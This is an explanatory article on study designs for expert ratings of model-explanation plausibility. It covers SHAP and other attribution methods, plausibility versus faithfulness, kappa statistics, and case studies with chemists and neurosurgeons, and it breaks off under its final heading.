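# How domain experts rate the plausibility of model explanations: study designs and their pitfalls

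## What attribution explanations are and what plausibility means

A feature attribution explains one output of a machine-learning model by scoring how much each part of the input (a laboratory value, a word, a pixel, an atom) influenced that output. People use such explanations because many of the most accurate models, including deep neural networks, have too many parameters for anyone to follow how they reach an answer. In a hospital, a feature attribution typically appears as a bar chart beside a prediction or as a *heatmap*, which colours the parts of a scan that influenced the model most.

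To evaluate an attribution, researchers often show it to doctors, chemists or other specialists and ask whether it agrees with their own reasoning. This measures the attribution's *plausibility*. A separate property, *faithfulness*, is how accurately the explanation reflects what the model relied on. An explanation can have either property without the other, which makes expert ratings harder to interpret than they seem.

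### Three measurements and a risk score

A hypothetical linear model estimates the risk that a patient with an infection will die within 30 days. It uses the patient's age, systolic blood pressure, and blood lactate, a substance that often builds up when tissues get too little oxygen. Each year of age adds 0.4 percentage points of risk, each unit of lactate adds 4 points, and each unit of blood pressure subtracts 0.2 points. The model estimates a 10% risk for a patient with the hospital's average values and a 23% risk for a new patient who is 70 and has high lactate.

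An attribution accounts for the 13-point difference between the two. For a linear model whose inputs vary independently, each input's share is its weight times the difference between the patient's value and the average value (Lundberg and Lee, 2017, *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*).

| Measurement | Patient | Hospital average | Weight | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 70 | 60 | +0.4 | +4 |
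| Lactate | 4.5 | 1.5 | +4 | +12 |
| Blood pressure | 140 | 125 | −0.2 | −3 |

The scores add up to 23 (10 + 4 + 12 − 3). Lactate raised the estimate the most, and the healthy blood pressure lowered it slightly.

But the scores depend on the comparison. Suppose the hospital compares the same patient with its average intensive care patient, who is 65, has a lactate of 4.0 and a blood pressure of 110, and gets a model output of 25%. The scores become +2 for age, +2 for lactate and −6 for blood pressure. Blood pressure now has the largest score, although neither the model nor the patient has changed. Both charts are correct, because the first explains why the risk is well above the hospital average and the second why it is slightly below the intensive care average. A doctor who sees the second chart without knowing what the patient was compared with may well think it odd.

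In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the mathematics behind these methods, Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude that no attribution method is free of such assumptions. They ask researchers to report the assumptions alongside the scores.

### How the methods obtain their scores

Most models are not linear, so the influence of one feature depends on the others. Lundberg and Lee's SHAP method handles this with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among cooperating players. SHAP starts from a reference output, adds the features one at a time, and records how much each one changes the expected output. It repeats this for every possible order of the features and averages the results for each feature.

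In one of Lundberg and Lee's examples, a sickness score is 5 if a person has only a fever or only a cough, 2 if the person has both, and 0 otherwise. Suppose a person has both symptoms and the reference person has neither. If the fever is counted first, it adds 5 and the cough then subtracts 3. If the cough is counted first, the two amounts swap. Each symptom therefore averages +1, and the two scores sum to the output of 2. Lundberg and Lee prove that only Shapley values satisfy three conditions: the scores sum to the model's output, absent features get zero, and a feature's score never falls when a change to the model makes that feature contribute more. Exact calculation becomes slow as the number of features grows, so software usually approximates the values.

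LIME explains a model's output for one input by making many copies of that input with some parts switched off and running the model on each copy. It then fits a linear model to the outputs, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original, and uses the coefficients as the scores. Switching a part off means deleting a word from a text, or replacing a patch of an image with the average of its neighbours. Lundberg and Lee point out that LIME's usual weighting is chosen heuristically, so its scores may not sum to the model's output.

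Heatmap methods mostly use gradients, which measure how much the output would change if one number inside the network changed slightly. A saliency map plots this for every pixel. Grad-CAM takes the gradients at the network's last convolutional layer, where the image has shrunk to a coarse grid, so its maps tend to show soft blobs. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a reference image, often a blank one, to the real image. Occlusion, which doesn't use gradients, covers one region at a time and records how the output changes. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) counted 101 uses of explanation methods across 51 studies with clinicians. Of these, 45 were gradient-based, including 20 uses of Grad-CAM.

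These methods often disagree about the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (1 means identical feature rankings). An expert's rating therefore applies to a particular combination of model, method and reference, not to the model's reasoning in general.

### Plausibility and faithfulness

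The distinction between plausibility and faithfulness is usually credited to Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), although it is older. Their opinion paper, *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, is about language models, but its argument applies to any model. It defines plausibility as "how convincing the interpretation is to humans" and faithfulness as how accurately the interpretation reflects the model's true reasoning process. Other researchers define plausibility as a match with what people expect. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, includes in this similarity to the reasons that an expert would pick as correct. An explanation can be plausible under one definition but not the other, since a doctor may find a chart convincing despite having had different reasons in mind.

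Researchers measure plausibility in two ways. They ask people to rate an explanation, or they collect explanations from people and compute their overlap with the model's. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) raises a problem with each. Ratings depend on who gives them, because technical vocabulary may persuade a layperson where a doctor would notice a mistake. Measuring overlap with one reference explanation penalises any other valid line of reasoning, and specialists often reach the same conclusion through different reasoning.

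A variation on the risk model shows that an attribution can be faithful without being plausible, and vice versa. A second model could ignore lactate and blood pressure and add 1.3 points for each year of age above 60, and still give 23% for the same patient. With the hospital average as the reference, a faithful attribution for this model is +13 for age and zero for the other two. Most doctors would find that implausible, because they would expect a lactate of 4.5 to affect the prediction. If a faulty program printed the first model's chart (+4, +12, −3) beside the second model's prediction, doctors would find the chart plausible and its values would still add up to +13, but it would be unfaithful.

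A doctor who sees the measurements, the prediction and the chart cannot tell which of the two models is running. Setting lactate to 1.5 would reveal which one it is, because the first model's estimate drops by 12 points while the second's does not change.

Jacovi and Goldberg make a more general version of this point, arguing that human judgement cannot measure faithfulness. If people understood the model well enough to check an explanation of it, they would not need the explanation. For the same reason, nobody can write an answer key of correct explanations. People can judge plausibility, which is whether the reasons look like good ones. Jacovi and Goldberg also reject comparison with human-written explanations as a test of faithfulness, because those explanations record what a model *should* do, and a faithful explanation of a wrong prediction ought to look wrong.

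They extend the argument to studies that measure whether explanations help people perform a task. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the highlights on meaningful words and would make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached its answers.

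The argument is strongest when nobody can inspect the model. A doctor who had the weights of the linear risk model could check its chart with simple arithmetic, without using any medical training. Medical training helps the doctor judge whether the model's reasons are good ones. When a doctor rejects a chart, it could mean that the model relies on poor reasons or that the chart misrepresents a model that relies on good ones, and we can't tell which from the rating alone.

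There is experimental evidence that more plausible explanations do not always come with better-behaved models. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) compared training objectives meant to steer models away from shortcuts, which are features that happen to correlate with the right answer in the training data. The objectives that made explanations most plausible were mostly not the ones that most reduced reliance on the shortcut. The comparison was possible because the setting was controlled and the shortcut was known. Some researchers go further and argue that evaluation should drop plausibility as a criterion.

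Faithfulness is also hard to measure. A *sufficiency* test keeps only the features that an explanation names and checks whether the output stays the same. A *comprehensiveness* test removes those features and checks whether the output falls. Suppose a model raises an alarm if lactate is high or blood pressure is low, and a patient has both. An explanation that names only lactate passes the sufficiency test, because high lactate is enough to trigger the alarm, but fails the comprehensiveness test, because low blood pressure keeps the alarm on when lactate is removed. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that these two tests and a third common one can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. Researchers who use automatic tests instead of expert ratings therefore still have to justify which test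 suits their purpose. Jacovi and Goldberg had already suggested treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, because any explanation simpler than the model must leave something out.

### The human comparison in the SHAP paper

Jacovi and Goldberg list Lundberg and Lee's paper among those that conflate the two properties. The paper, which popularized SHAP, includes a small experiment under the heading of consistency with human intuition. Lundberg and Lee recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and asked them to divide credit for an output among its inputs. Thirty people worked on the sickness score described above. Another 52 read a story about three men who together earned $1 for each question their best scorer answered correctly. The men answered 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly, so they earned $5, which the Shapley value divides into $3, $2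 and $0. Lundberg and Lee report that people's answers agreed much more closely with SHAP than with LIME or DeepLIFT, another attribution method.

"A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions" assumes that a good explanation should match the explanations of people who understand the model. The participants knew the rule that produced each output, so the experiment is better than the criticism suggests, but this condition also limits what the result shows. The Shapley value resembled the way people share out credit in two toy problems, and the published comparison uses only the most common answer, which hides how many people answered differently. The experiment offers no evidence about a doctor looking at a model whose rule nobody can state, which is the situation in which hospitals use SHAP.

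### The steps of an expert rating study

Studies differ in which of the following steps they include, but the order is fairly standard.

1. The researchers choose the cases. Easy cases flatter both the model and the explanation, and a sample without any wrong predictions cannot show how experts react to a plausible chart beside an error.
2. They instruct the experts on what the bars or colours mean, what the reference is, and what to judge. "Is this what you would look at?" and "Is this what the model looked at?" are different questions, and by Jacovi and Goldberg's argument an expert can answer only the first.
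3. Each expert answers the case alone, before seeing anything from the model. This *blind prediction* protects against *anchoring*, the pull that a first number or answer exerts on later judgements. It also gives the researchers a record of who agreed with the model to begin with.
4. The researchers show the explanation, with or without the model's answer. They may shuffle the order of presentation, and they may mix in *control explanations* (random, altered or empty ones) to learn what rating an uninformative explanation receives.
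5. The expert rates the explanation, usually on a *Likert scale*, an ordered set of options such as 1 for "strongly disagree" to 5 for "strongly agree".
6. The expert comments, in writing, in an interview or by thinking aloud while working. A score of 2 may mean that the heatmap marks the wrong organ or that its colours are hard to read, and only the comment tells these apart.
7. The researchers analyse the ratings: averages, differences between methods or groups of experts, and how far the experts agree with one another.

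### How researchers run these studies in healthcare

Medicine has the largest body of such work, and three recent reviews describe it. The reviews cover studies of trust, usefulness and diagnostic accuracy as well as plausibility, so their figures describe all these kinds of study together.

The studies are small. Gambetti, Han and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, found that 31 evaluations of clinical decision support typically had fewer than 25 clinicians. In the 51 imaging studies that Ud Din and colleagues reviewed, the number of clinicians ranged from 1 to 118, with a median of 10. They rate about 60% of these studies as having a high risk of bias, partly because they give that rating to any study with fewer than ten clinicians, however carefully it was designed.

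*A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed picture. Of the 82 studies reviewed, 41 were purely quantitative, 10 were purely qualitative, and 31 mixed the two, for example by adding an interview to a Likert questionnaire. About half of the quantitative studies had 16 participants or fewer, and only six of those named the sample size as a limitation. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues consider such samples too small to test hypotheses and recommend thorough interviews when experts are scarce. Feature attributions appeared in 58 of the 82 studies, most often from SHAP. Only four studies compared several explanation methods, so in most cases there is no other method's rating to help judge whether a rating is high or low.

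In most of the studies, the researchers wrote their own questionnaires, and almost none of these reused a question from an earlier study. An average of 4.1 in one study and 3.6 in another may therefore measure different things. Case selection also varies, and only 11 of the 82 studies took the difficulty of the cases into account. Eight did so when choosing the cases, for instance by using disease severity or difficulty scores from other clinicians, and three asked the participants how hard the cases were.

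In the same review, Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues found 25 studies that measured "information expectedness", meaning how far the user anticipated what the explanation showed, which is close to plausibility as a match. They found only one that measured whether the explanation was correct about the model's reasoning. The imbalance is partly due to their method, since they excluded work without human participants and most tests of faithfulness need none. Still, a reader of one of these studies will usually learn whether clinicians expected the explanation, but not whether it was true of the model.

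The participants could not have made up for this with their own knowledge either. Nine of the 116 participant groups in the review were known to have expertise in both the medical field and machine learning. For most of the others, the researchers did not report whether they had expertise in machine learning.

### Measuring agreement between raters

If two cardiologists give the same heatmap a 5 and a 1, their average of 3 describes nobody's opinion. Researchers therefore report *inter-rater agreement*, the degree to which raters give the same items the same scores. The plain percentage of matching ratings is easy to understand, but two people who tick boxes at random will also match some of the time. Cohen's kappa, a coefficient for two raters, corrects for this:

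kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two raters would match if each used every rating as often as they actually did, but their ratings were unrelated. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level, and negative below that. Fleiss' kappa applies the same idea to more than two raters.

The correction can give surprising results. Suppose two raters judge the same ten explanations, and each calls nine plausible, with eight in common.

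| | Rater B: plausible | Rater B: implausible |
|---|---|---|
| Rater A: plausible | 8 | 1 |
| Rater A: implausible | 1 | 0 |

The two raters agree on 8 of 10 items, or 80%. By chance, both would say "plausible" for 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of items and "implausible" for 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so they would agree on 82% by chance. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about −0.11, which means they agreed less often than expected by chance.

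Statisticians call this the kappa paradox, and *Measuring agreement among several raters* notes that it affects all kappa-type coefficients. It occurs when one answer is much more common than the other. If each rater had called five explanations plausible and five implausible, the same 80% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.6. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* describes the underlying objection that raters may agree most cases are positive because most are, but kappa discounts this agreement as chance. Rating studies have this problem whenever experts find most of the explanations plausible.

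The low kappa is still informative. The two raters never agreed that an explanation was bad, so their answers give no evidence that they can identify bad ones. Kappa reflects this problem while the percentage does not, which is a good reason to publish both, along with the table itself. Including explanations that should score badly also helps, because it spreads the ratings over the scale.

Other coefficients estimate chance agreement differently. AC1, for example, stays close to the observed agreement in lopsided tables, as *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* found for a table of this kind. In the example above, AC1 is about 0.76 and kappa is −0.11, so readers who see only one of the two values will form opposite impressions of the same twenty ratings. Kappa is also unstable with so few items. If rater B had switched one answer, so that both raters called the same explanation implausible,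 kappa would have risen from −0.11 to 0.62.

Kappa in its basic form treats every mismatch alike, which suits yes-or-no judgements better than Likert scales, where a 4 against a 5 is a much smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5. Krippendorff's alpha takes this into account. It counts disagreement in place of agreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

The researcher chooses how to weight the distance between two ratings. With squared differences, for example, ratings of 4 and 5 count as 1 apart, and ratings of 1 and 5 count as 16 apart. Alpha also works with any number of raters and with missing ratings, which helps when busy specialists skip some cases. The paradox also affects alpha, which is about −0.06 for the two raters in the example.

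## Medicinal chemists choosing among unlabelled atom maps

When a promising drug molecule dissolves poorly, medicinal chemists want to know which atoms are responsible so they can change them in the next version. An atom map is a feature attribution that colours each atom by its score. *Improving Molecular Graph Neural Network Explainability with Orthonormalization and Induced Sparsity* (Henderson, Clevert and Montanari, 2021) reports a survey in which 15 medicinal chemists at Bayer, the drug company where all three authors worked, chose among such maps for 24 molecules. The survey is small and a few years old, but nobody involved knew which method had produced which map, and one of the maps was a control.

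### Where the maps came from

The underlying model treats a molecule as a network of atoms joined by bonds. Each atom starts with a list of 75 numbers that describe features such as its element and charge. In two rounds, the model mixes each atom's numbers with those of its neighbours, so that each atom's new list also reflects its surroundings. The model then averages each entry of the list over all atoms, rescales the averages, and multiplies them by learned weights to predict a property.

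Class activation mapping (CAM) applies the same weights to single atoms:

score of an atom = sum over all entries of (weight × the atom's number)

If an atom's numbers are 2, 1 and −1 and the weights are 3, −1 and 0.5, its score is 6 − 1 − 0.5 = 4.5. A variant called TopRep keeps only the largest weight, which gives 6.

In an ordinary model, many entries contribute to each prediction and their patterns can overlap, so Henderson and colleagues expected the maps to confuse users. They added two terms to the training. The first, orthonormalization, discourages overlap between the entries' patterns over a molecule. The second uses the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, to push the model to put most of its weight on a few entries. The chemists saw one map from an ordinary model and three from a model trained with both terms (the "regularised" model).

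| Map | Model | What the colours show |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline CAM | Ordinary | All entries, weighted |
| Regularised CAM | Regularised | All entries, weighted |
| TopRep | Regularised | The entry with the largest weight |
| Random | Regularised | One entry picked at random |

Both models learned from Bayer's own measurements of 537,443 compounds. For the survey, Henderson and colleagues chose molecules from public datasets that had a known problem: very low solubility, a low melting point, or a high logD, which means the compound dissolves much more readily in an oily solvent than in water. They then dropped molecules the models had got badly wrong, such as insoluble compounds with a predicted solubility above 30 mg per litre. This left 10 molecules for solubility, 8 for logD and 6 for melting point.

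Excluding badly wrong predictions is defensible, because a faithful map of one would have lost votes for looking wrong. But it meant that the chemists never judged maps in the cases where a convincing map could do the most harm.

### The question and the hidden methods

A typical question was "Which atoms drive the low solubility of the molecule?" Green marked atoms that lower solubility and magenta marked atoms that raise it. The chemists could pick one of the four maps, choose "No answer convinces me", or skip the question. They reason about such properties every day but had not worked on these molecules.

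The chemists were asked about the molecule, not the model, so their answers measure plausibility. Henderson and colleagues acknowledged this, writing that they wanted attributions closer to chemists' instincts. They had no correct attributions to compare against, because nobody can reliably calculate a property like solubility from a structure, let alone divide it among the atoms.

The maps appeared in a random order for each question, and neither the chemists nor the researchers knew which method had produced which map. The chemists might otherwise have favoured a method their colleagues had invented. Researchers who know the order can also unintentionally reveal the answer they hope for while explaining the survey.

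Even with the names hidden, chemists might prefer a tidy map to a cluttered one whether or not it marks the right atoms. The random map helps test for this because, like TopRep, it shows a single entry of the regularised model. A chemist who merely liked tidy maps would have had little reason to pick TopRep over the random map.

### What the random map adds

Across all questions, the chemists picked TopRep (p < 0.001) and regularised CAM (p = 0.01) more often than expected by chance. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the chemists had no preference. TopRep did best for solubility and melting point, and regularised CAM for logD. The votes were most lopsided for logD and most evenly spread for melting point.

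Henderson and colleagues included a random map as a control and found no statistically significant difference between it and baseline CAM (p = 0.07). Without that control, a reader would have learned only that baseline CAM came behind the two new methods, and might have assumed that it was still reasonably good.

A p-value of 0.07 means that the survey did not detect a difference, which is much weaker than showing that there is none. The random map is also a stronger baseline than noise would be. It shows something a trained model had learned about the molecule, so it may well highlight a whole ring or another group that a chemist would recognise, even though its colours are unrelated to the property in question.

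Baseline CAM performed well when Henderson and colleagues tested it on an artificial task with a known answer, in which separate models had to detect benzene rings. It scored about 0.99 out of 1 at picking out the ring atoms, compared with about 0.61 for random attributions, and regularisation barely changed its score. Regularisation made the Bayer models slightly worse at predicting all ten of the properties they covered, so the chemists preferred maps from the less accurate models.

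### Answers that are not independent

Fifteen chemists answering 24 questions each would have given 360 answers, but some skipped questions, so the total was lower. Henderson and colleagues say they used a binomial test, but they don't say how many answers it included, what share they expected by chance, or whether they adjusted for having several answers from each chemist. A standard binomial test assumes that answers are independent, so the published p-values probably rest on that assumption.

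Whether a map's vote count is significant depends on the share expected by chance, which is 25% if only the four maps count and 20% if "No answer convinces me" counts as a fifth option. A map with 90 of 360 votes would be exactly at chance in the first case, but would have a p-value of about 0.01 in the second.

The bigger problem is that the votes are not independent. If a map happens to colour an obviously greasy part of one molecule, most of the chemists will pick it because of that same coincidence. A chemist who likes compact highlights may also keep picking the same method.

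The published votes show that the chemists' choice of map depended on the molecule. Across the eight logD questions, regularised CAM received between 0 and 10 votes, with a median of 7. If all 15 chemists had answered and each independently had a 40% chance of picking that map, it would have received no votes on a given molecule only about once in 2,000 times. Even with ten chemists answering, this would have happened less than once in 100 times.

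Statisticians estimate the damage with a simple formula:

effective number of answers = number of answers / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here m is the number of answers per molecule and r is the correlation between two answers about the same molecule. With 360 answers, 15 per molecule and a correlation of 0.2, the effective number of answers is 360 / 3.8, or about 95. If the chemists always agreed with one another, it would be 24. Suppose a map gets 110 votes when chance predicts 90. The p-value is about 0.01 if the answers are independent, but the same share of votes gives a p-value of about 0.1 when the effective number is 95.

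A better test would shuffle the method names within each molecule thousands of times and count how often a method gets at least as many votes as it actually did. Shuffling preserves the chemists' agreement about each molecule, so the test would not count that agreement as extra evidence. Henderson and colleagues published enough data to run this test, since it needs only the combined answers to each question. Accounting for each chemist's habits as well would require the individual answers and a statistical model with separate terms for chemists and molecules.

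The preference for TopRep may well remain significant after such a correction, but the result for regularised CAM (p = 0.01) is less secure. The comparison of baseline CAM with the random map would become even less certain. All the chemists worked for one company and may share its habits of thought, which no correction can fix.

### Choosing the best map or rating each one

Asking for the best map lets the chemist compare the maps side by side, which makes small differences easier to see, and it doesn't matter whether the chemist is a harsh or generous marker. But the answer is only relative. The hypothetical ratings below, from 1 (poor) to 5 (good), would give the same result for both molecules if the chemist had to choose.

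| | Map A | Map B | Map C | Map D | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecule 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | A |
| Molecule 2 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 1 | A |

The chemist chooses map A for molecule 1 despite thinking it is poor. For molecule 2, maps B and C are nearly as good as A but score no higher than D. The option "No answer convinces me" catches some cases like the first if chemists use it, but a chemist who finds one map slightly less wrong than the others may still choose that map.

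Molecule 2 suggests another reading of the result for baseline CAM. A method that came second on every question would get no votes, just like a random map that always came last. Similar maps can also split the vote. Regularised CAM and TopRep use the same model, and where their maps looked alike, each probably took votes from the other. Asking the chemists to rank all four maps, or to compare them in pairs, would have shown whether either of these happened.

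Rating each map separately shows how good the rater thinks it is and lets researchers ask more than one question about it. In *Extracting human interpretable structure-property relationships in chemistry*, Wellawatte and Schwaller (2023) asked three chemists to score 15 explanations for accuracy and interpretability. Each of the five tasks had three explanations: a SHAP plot, a text by ChatGPT, and a text by their own tool, XpertAI, which combines SHAP results with published research. ChatGPT scored higher than XpertAI for accuracy, but the chemists found its texts less specific to the data, a trade-off that a single vote for the best explanation would have hidden.

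The same thing can happen with lay raters. In *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025), 100 participants scored descriptions of what single neurons in image models respond to. For a model that identifies bird species, one method's descriptions had the highest average score for matching the images (3.83 out of 5) but averaged only 2.59 for relevance. The method tended to produce labels such as "bird", which are correct but useless for telling species apart.

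With ratings, one chemist's 3 may be another's 4, and if nearly every map gets a 4, the scores can't separate the methods. Ratings are also no easier to blind than choices. In Wellawatte and Schwaller's study, anyone could tell a SHAP plot from a page of text, so removing the method names would not have hidden which explanations came from SHAP.

### Balancing the order

The order of the maps can affect judgements, because some people favour the first option they see, a mediocre map looks better straight after a terrible one, and raters get tired. If one method's maps always come first, its score reflects both their quality and their position.

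Wellawatte and Schwaller had this problem in a second comparison, judged by Claude, an AI model. They removed the names from the texts but labelled XpertAI's text "Explanation A" and ChatGPT's "Explanation B". Claude preferred XpertAI's text in four of the five tasks, but we can't tell how much of that preference was due to the order.

Randomizing the order of the maps prevents systematic bias, but with few questions, some maps can still appear first more often than others. Over the 24 questions in the Bayer survey, each of the four maps should have appeared first about six times, but anything from two to ten would not have been surprising. Henderson and colleagues describe the order as random for each question, not for each chemist. If all the chemists saw the same order, any effect of position would have shifted their votes on each molecule in the same direction.

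A *Latin square* removes the unevenness. For methods A, B and C, researchers split the raters into three equal groups and give each group a different order.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | A | B | C |
| Group 2 | B | C | A |
| Group 3 | C | A | B |

Each method appears once in each position. If coming first adds 0.3 points to a rating, every method gets that bonus from a third of the raters, so all three averages rise by 0.1 and the differences between them stay the same.

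This square doesn't balance which method directly follows which. B directly follows A in two of the groups, but A never directly follows B. Adding the three reversed orders (CBA, ACB and BAC) fixes this. Four methods can be balanced with only four orders, for example ABDC, BCAD, CDBA and DACB. With 24 molecules, each of the Bayer chemists could have seen each of these four orders six times.

### Answers before further information

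The Bayer chemists made no blind predictions, so there is no record of which atoms they would have marked themselves. More recent studies often collect answers in stages, so that later information can't influence earlier judgements.

*VISEXMEM* (Roy, Leiter and Eger, 2026) used a simple version of this procedure to evaluate explanations of how well captions match images. Raters saw four explanations, labelled A to D in random order, and scored each from 1 to 5 on qualities such as correctness and clarity. They saw the image regions that some systems had highlighted as evidence only after these scores were final, so an impressive highlight could not raise the score of a weak text. The raters were three Master's students, so the study illustrates the procedure but not expert judgement.

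*Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (Yeo, Kang and colleagues, 2026) used a similar procedure with four experienced clinicians. They read pairs of texts explaining a model's predictions of whether intensive care patients would die. A language model wrote both texts, one from Integrated Gradients scores and the other from a new method that groups the predictive model's internal activity into clinical concepts such as "Progressive AKI" (acute kidney injury). For each of 50 patients, the clinicians chose which text gave better reasoning in terms of clinical concepts and which was more useful for deciding what to do next. They saw the texts in random order and didn't know which method each used. After locking these answers, they saw the analysis behind each text and judged which text was more faithful to its analysis.

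| Question | New method preferred | Integrated Gradients preferred | Tie | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical concepts | 39 | 4 | 7 | 0.04 |
| Usefulness for next steps | 23 | 9 | 18 | 0.18 |
| Faithfulness to the source | 4 | 4 | 42 | −0.06 |

The counts are majority votes. They look decisive for clinical concepts, but the kappa values are close to zero. Part of the reason is that the clinicians used ties very differently: on faithfulness, one called a tie for 45 of the 50 pairs and another never did. This shows why answers from one expert aren't independent. The clinicians also shared a general preference for the new method on clinical concepts but hardly agreed on which patients it applied to. Yeo and colleagues point out that when two clinicians both took a side, they agreed 68% of the time. But each favoured the new method so often that they would have agreed about 64%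 of the time by chance.

The concept names probably explain much of that preference. When Yeo and colleagues removed the names and had a language model repeat the comparison, the new method's lead on clinical concepts shrank from 33–15 to 24–23. Hiding the method and locking the answers could not prevent the names from having this effect, because they were part of the material used to produce one of the texts.

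In the closest recent parallel to the Bayer survey, *ChemExplain*, Chen, Baker and colleagues (2026) built a set of multiple-choice questions from chemistry papers. Each question shows a molecule or reaction, describes an observed effect, and offers four explanations based on different parts of the structure. Eight chemists answered 600 of these questions without access to the papers, then read the evidence from each paper and rated the quality of the question. Deciding which part of a structure causes an effect is much like judging a model's attributions, although these chemists were judging exam questions.

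On average, the chemists chose the paper's explanation 73.3% of the time, and individual scores ranged from 68.3% to 80.0%. At least five of the eight chose it for 94.0% of the 600 questions, but all eight did so for only 50. After reading the evidence, they gave the questions an average of 4.43 out of 5 for having an unambiguous correct answer. They had missed more than a quarter of the answers on average before reading it, so the later ratings alone would have made the answers seem more obvious to a chemist than they were.

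Expertise was also limited to particular areas of chemistry. One professor of organic and medicinal chemistry correctly answered 94.1% of the questions he marked as within his field, but only 42.3% of the others. The Bayer chemists were at least judging properties they deal with every day, but the survey has no first answers that could show how well each of them knew the molecules.

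## Six neurosurgeons scoring sixteen heatmap methods

In *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task*, Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2022) asked six neurosurgeons to score heatmaps for a model that classifies gliomas, a type of brain tumour, as lower-grade or high-grade from MRI scans. Doctors need to know the grade to plan treatment. The surgeons gave each heatmap a number, whereas the Bayer chemists had only picked the best of four maps. Jin and colleagues then tried to replace the surgeons' scores with a formula.

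### What the surgeons saw

An MRI examination for a brain tumour usually includes several types of scan. The model used four: T1, T2, T1C (a T1 scan taken after injecting a contrast dye that makes many tumours stand out) and FLAIR, which darkens fluid so that abnormal tissue is easier to see. Each heatmap therefore had four parts, one per scan type, with redder colours marking the areas that mattered more to the prediction. The heatmaps came from 16 attribution methods, including Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients, LIME and several approximations of SHAP.

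The survey took about an hour. The surgeons first learned how well the model had performed on its test set, where its accuracy averaged 88% over five training runs. They then watched a slice-by-slice video of a new patient's scans, alongside the model's predicted grade and the heatmaps. For each heatmap, they answered the question "how closely the highlighted areas of the heatmap match with your clinical judgment?" Jin and colleagues randomly chose one scan that the model had graded correctly and one that it had graded incorrectly. Two of the surgeons also gave a half-hour interview.

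Including a wrong prediction improved on the Bayer survey, which left out the worst predictions, but a single error can't show how surgeons react to errors in general. The surgeons did not grade the tumours themselves first, unlike the 35 neurosurgeons in the group's later trial, *Evaluating the clinical utility of artificial intelligence assistance and its explanation* (2024). A low score may therefore mean that a surgeon disagreed with the predicted grade, not the heatmap. The study also had no control heatmap, so nobody knows how the surgeons would have scored random colours.

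Five of the six neurosurgeons were residents, who are still training as specialists, and the sixth was doing a fellowship, which usually follows residency. They had practised neurosurgery for 3.2 years on average. Jin and colleagues recruited them through clinical collaborators and word of mouth at a local hospital. Radiologists were also eligible, but none took part.

### What a score of 75 leaves out

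One surgeon gave 75 out of 100 to a heatmap made by feature ablation, a method similar to occlusion. The surgeon thought the map had found the tumour very well on the FLAIR scan but wanted it to prioritise T1C. This mattered so much because T1C can take up most of the time spent reading scans; one commenter in the same study spent 90% of their reading time on it.

Without the first comment, a developer could not tell this complaint from another, such as colour spilling over the tumour's edge.

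A scale from 0 to 100 lets an expert record smaller differences than a five-point Likert scale, and researchers can average the scores or correlate them with other measurements. But the extra precision is only useful if the experts agree on what the numbers mean. Researchers can help by defining a few points on the scale, such as 50 for "the right area on the wrong type of scan".

Feature ablation averaged only 0.4 on the scale from 0 to 1 that Jin and colleagues used for publication. The surgeon who gave it 75 rated it well above that average, and the published comments do not explain the lower scores.

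### Turning the comments into a formula

Jin and colleagues concluded from the comments that a good heatmap should do two things. It should give priority to the scan types that matter, and within each scan it should mark the features that matter, which for this task lie inside the tumour. They combined the two in a measure called modality-specific feature importance (MSFI), "modality" being the technical word for a type of scan:

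MSFI = sum over scan types of (importance of the scan type × share of its heatmap inside the tumour) / sum of the importances

Jin and colleagues measured the importance of each scan type as a Shapley value, which they calculated by blanking out the tumour in different combinations of scans and recording how the model's accuracy changed. The tumour outlines are *masks* that physicians drew for BraTS, a public collection of brain scans. A hypothetical heatmap might score as follows.

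| Scan type | Importance to the model | Share of heatmap inside the tumour | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | 0.1 | 20% | 0.02 |
| T1C | 0.6 | 50% | 0.30 |
| T2 | 0 | 10% | 0 |
| FLAIR | 0.3 | 80% | 0.24 |

The importances add up to 1, so the MSFI is 0.56. A perfect heatmap would score 1.

This formula does not quite capture the surgeon's complaint, because the importances measure what the model relies on, not what surgeons prefer. If the model relied mainly on FLAIR, a map that marked the tumour well on FLAIR would score highly even though the surgeon wanted T1C.

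The formula also calculates the share of colour inside the tumour separately for each scan type, so the overall strength of the colours cancels out. If the example heatmap's T1C part faded to a tenth of its strength, half of its colour would still lie inside the tumour and the MSFI would still be 0.56. A surgeon would see almost no colour on T1C, a fault similar to the one for which the feature ablation map lost 25 points.

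### How well the formula predicted the ratings

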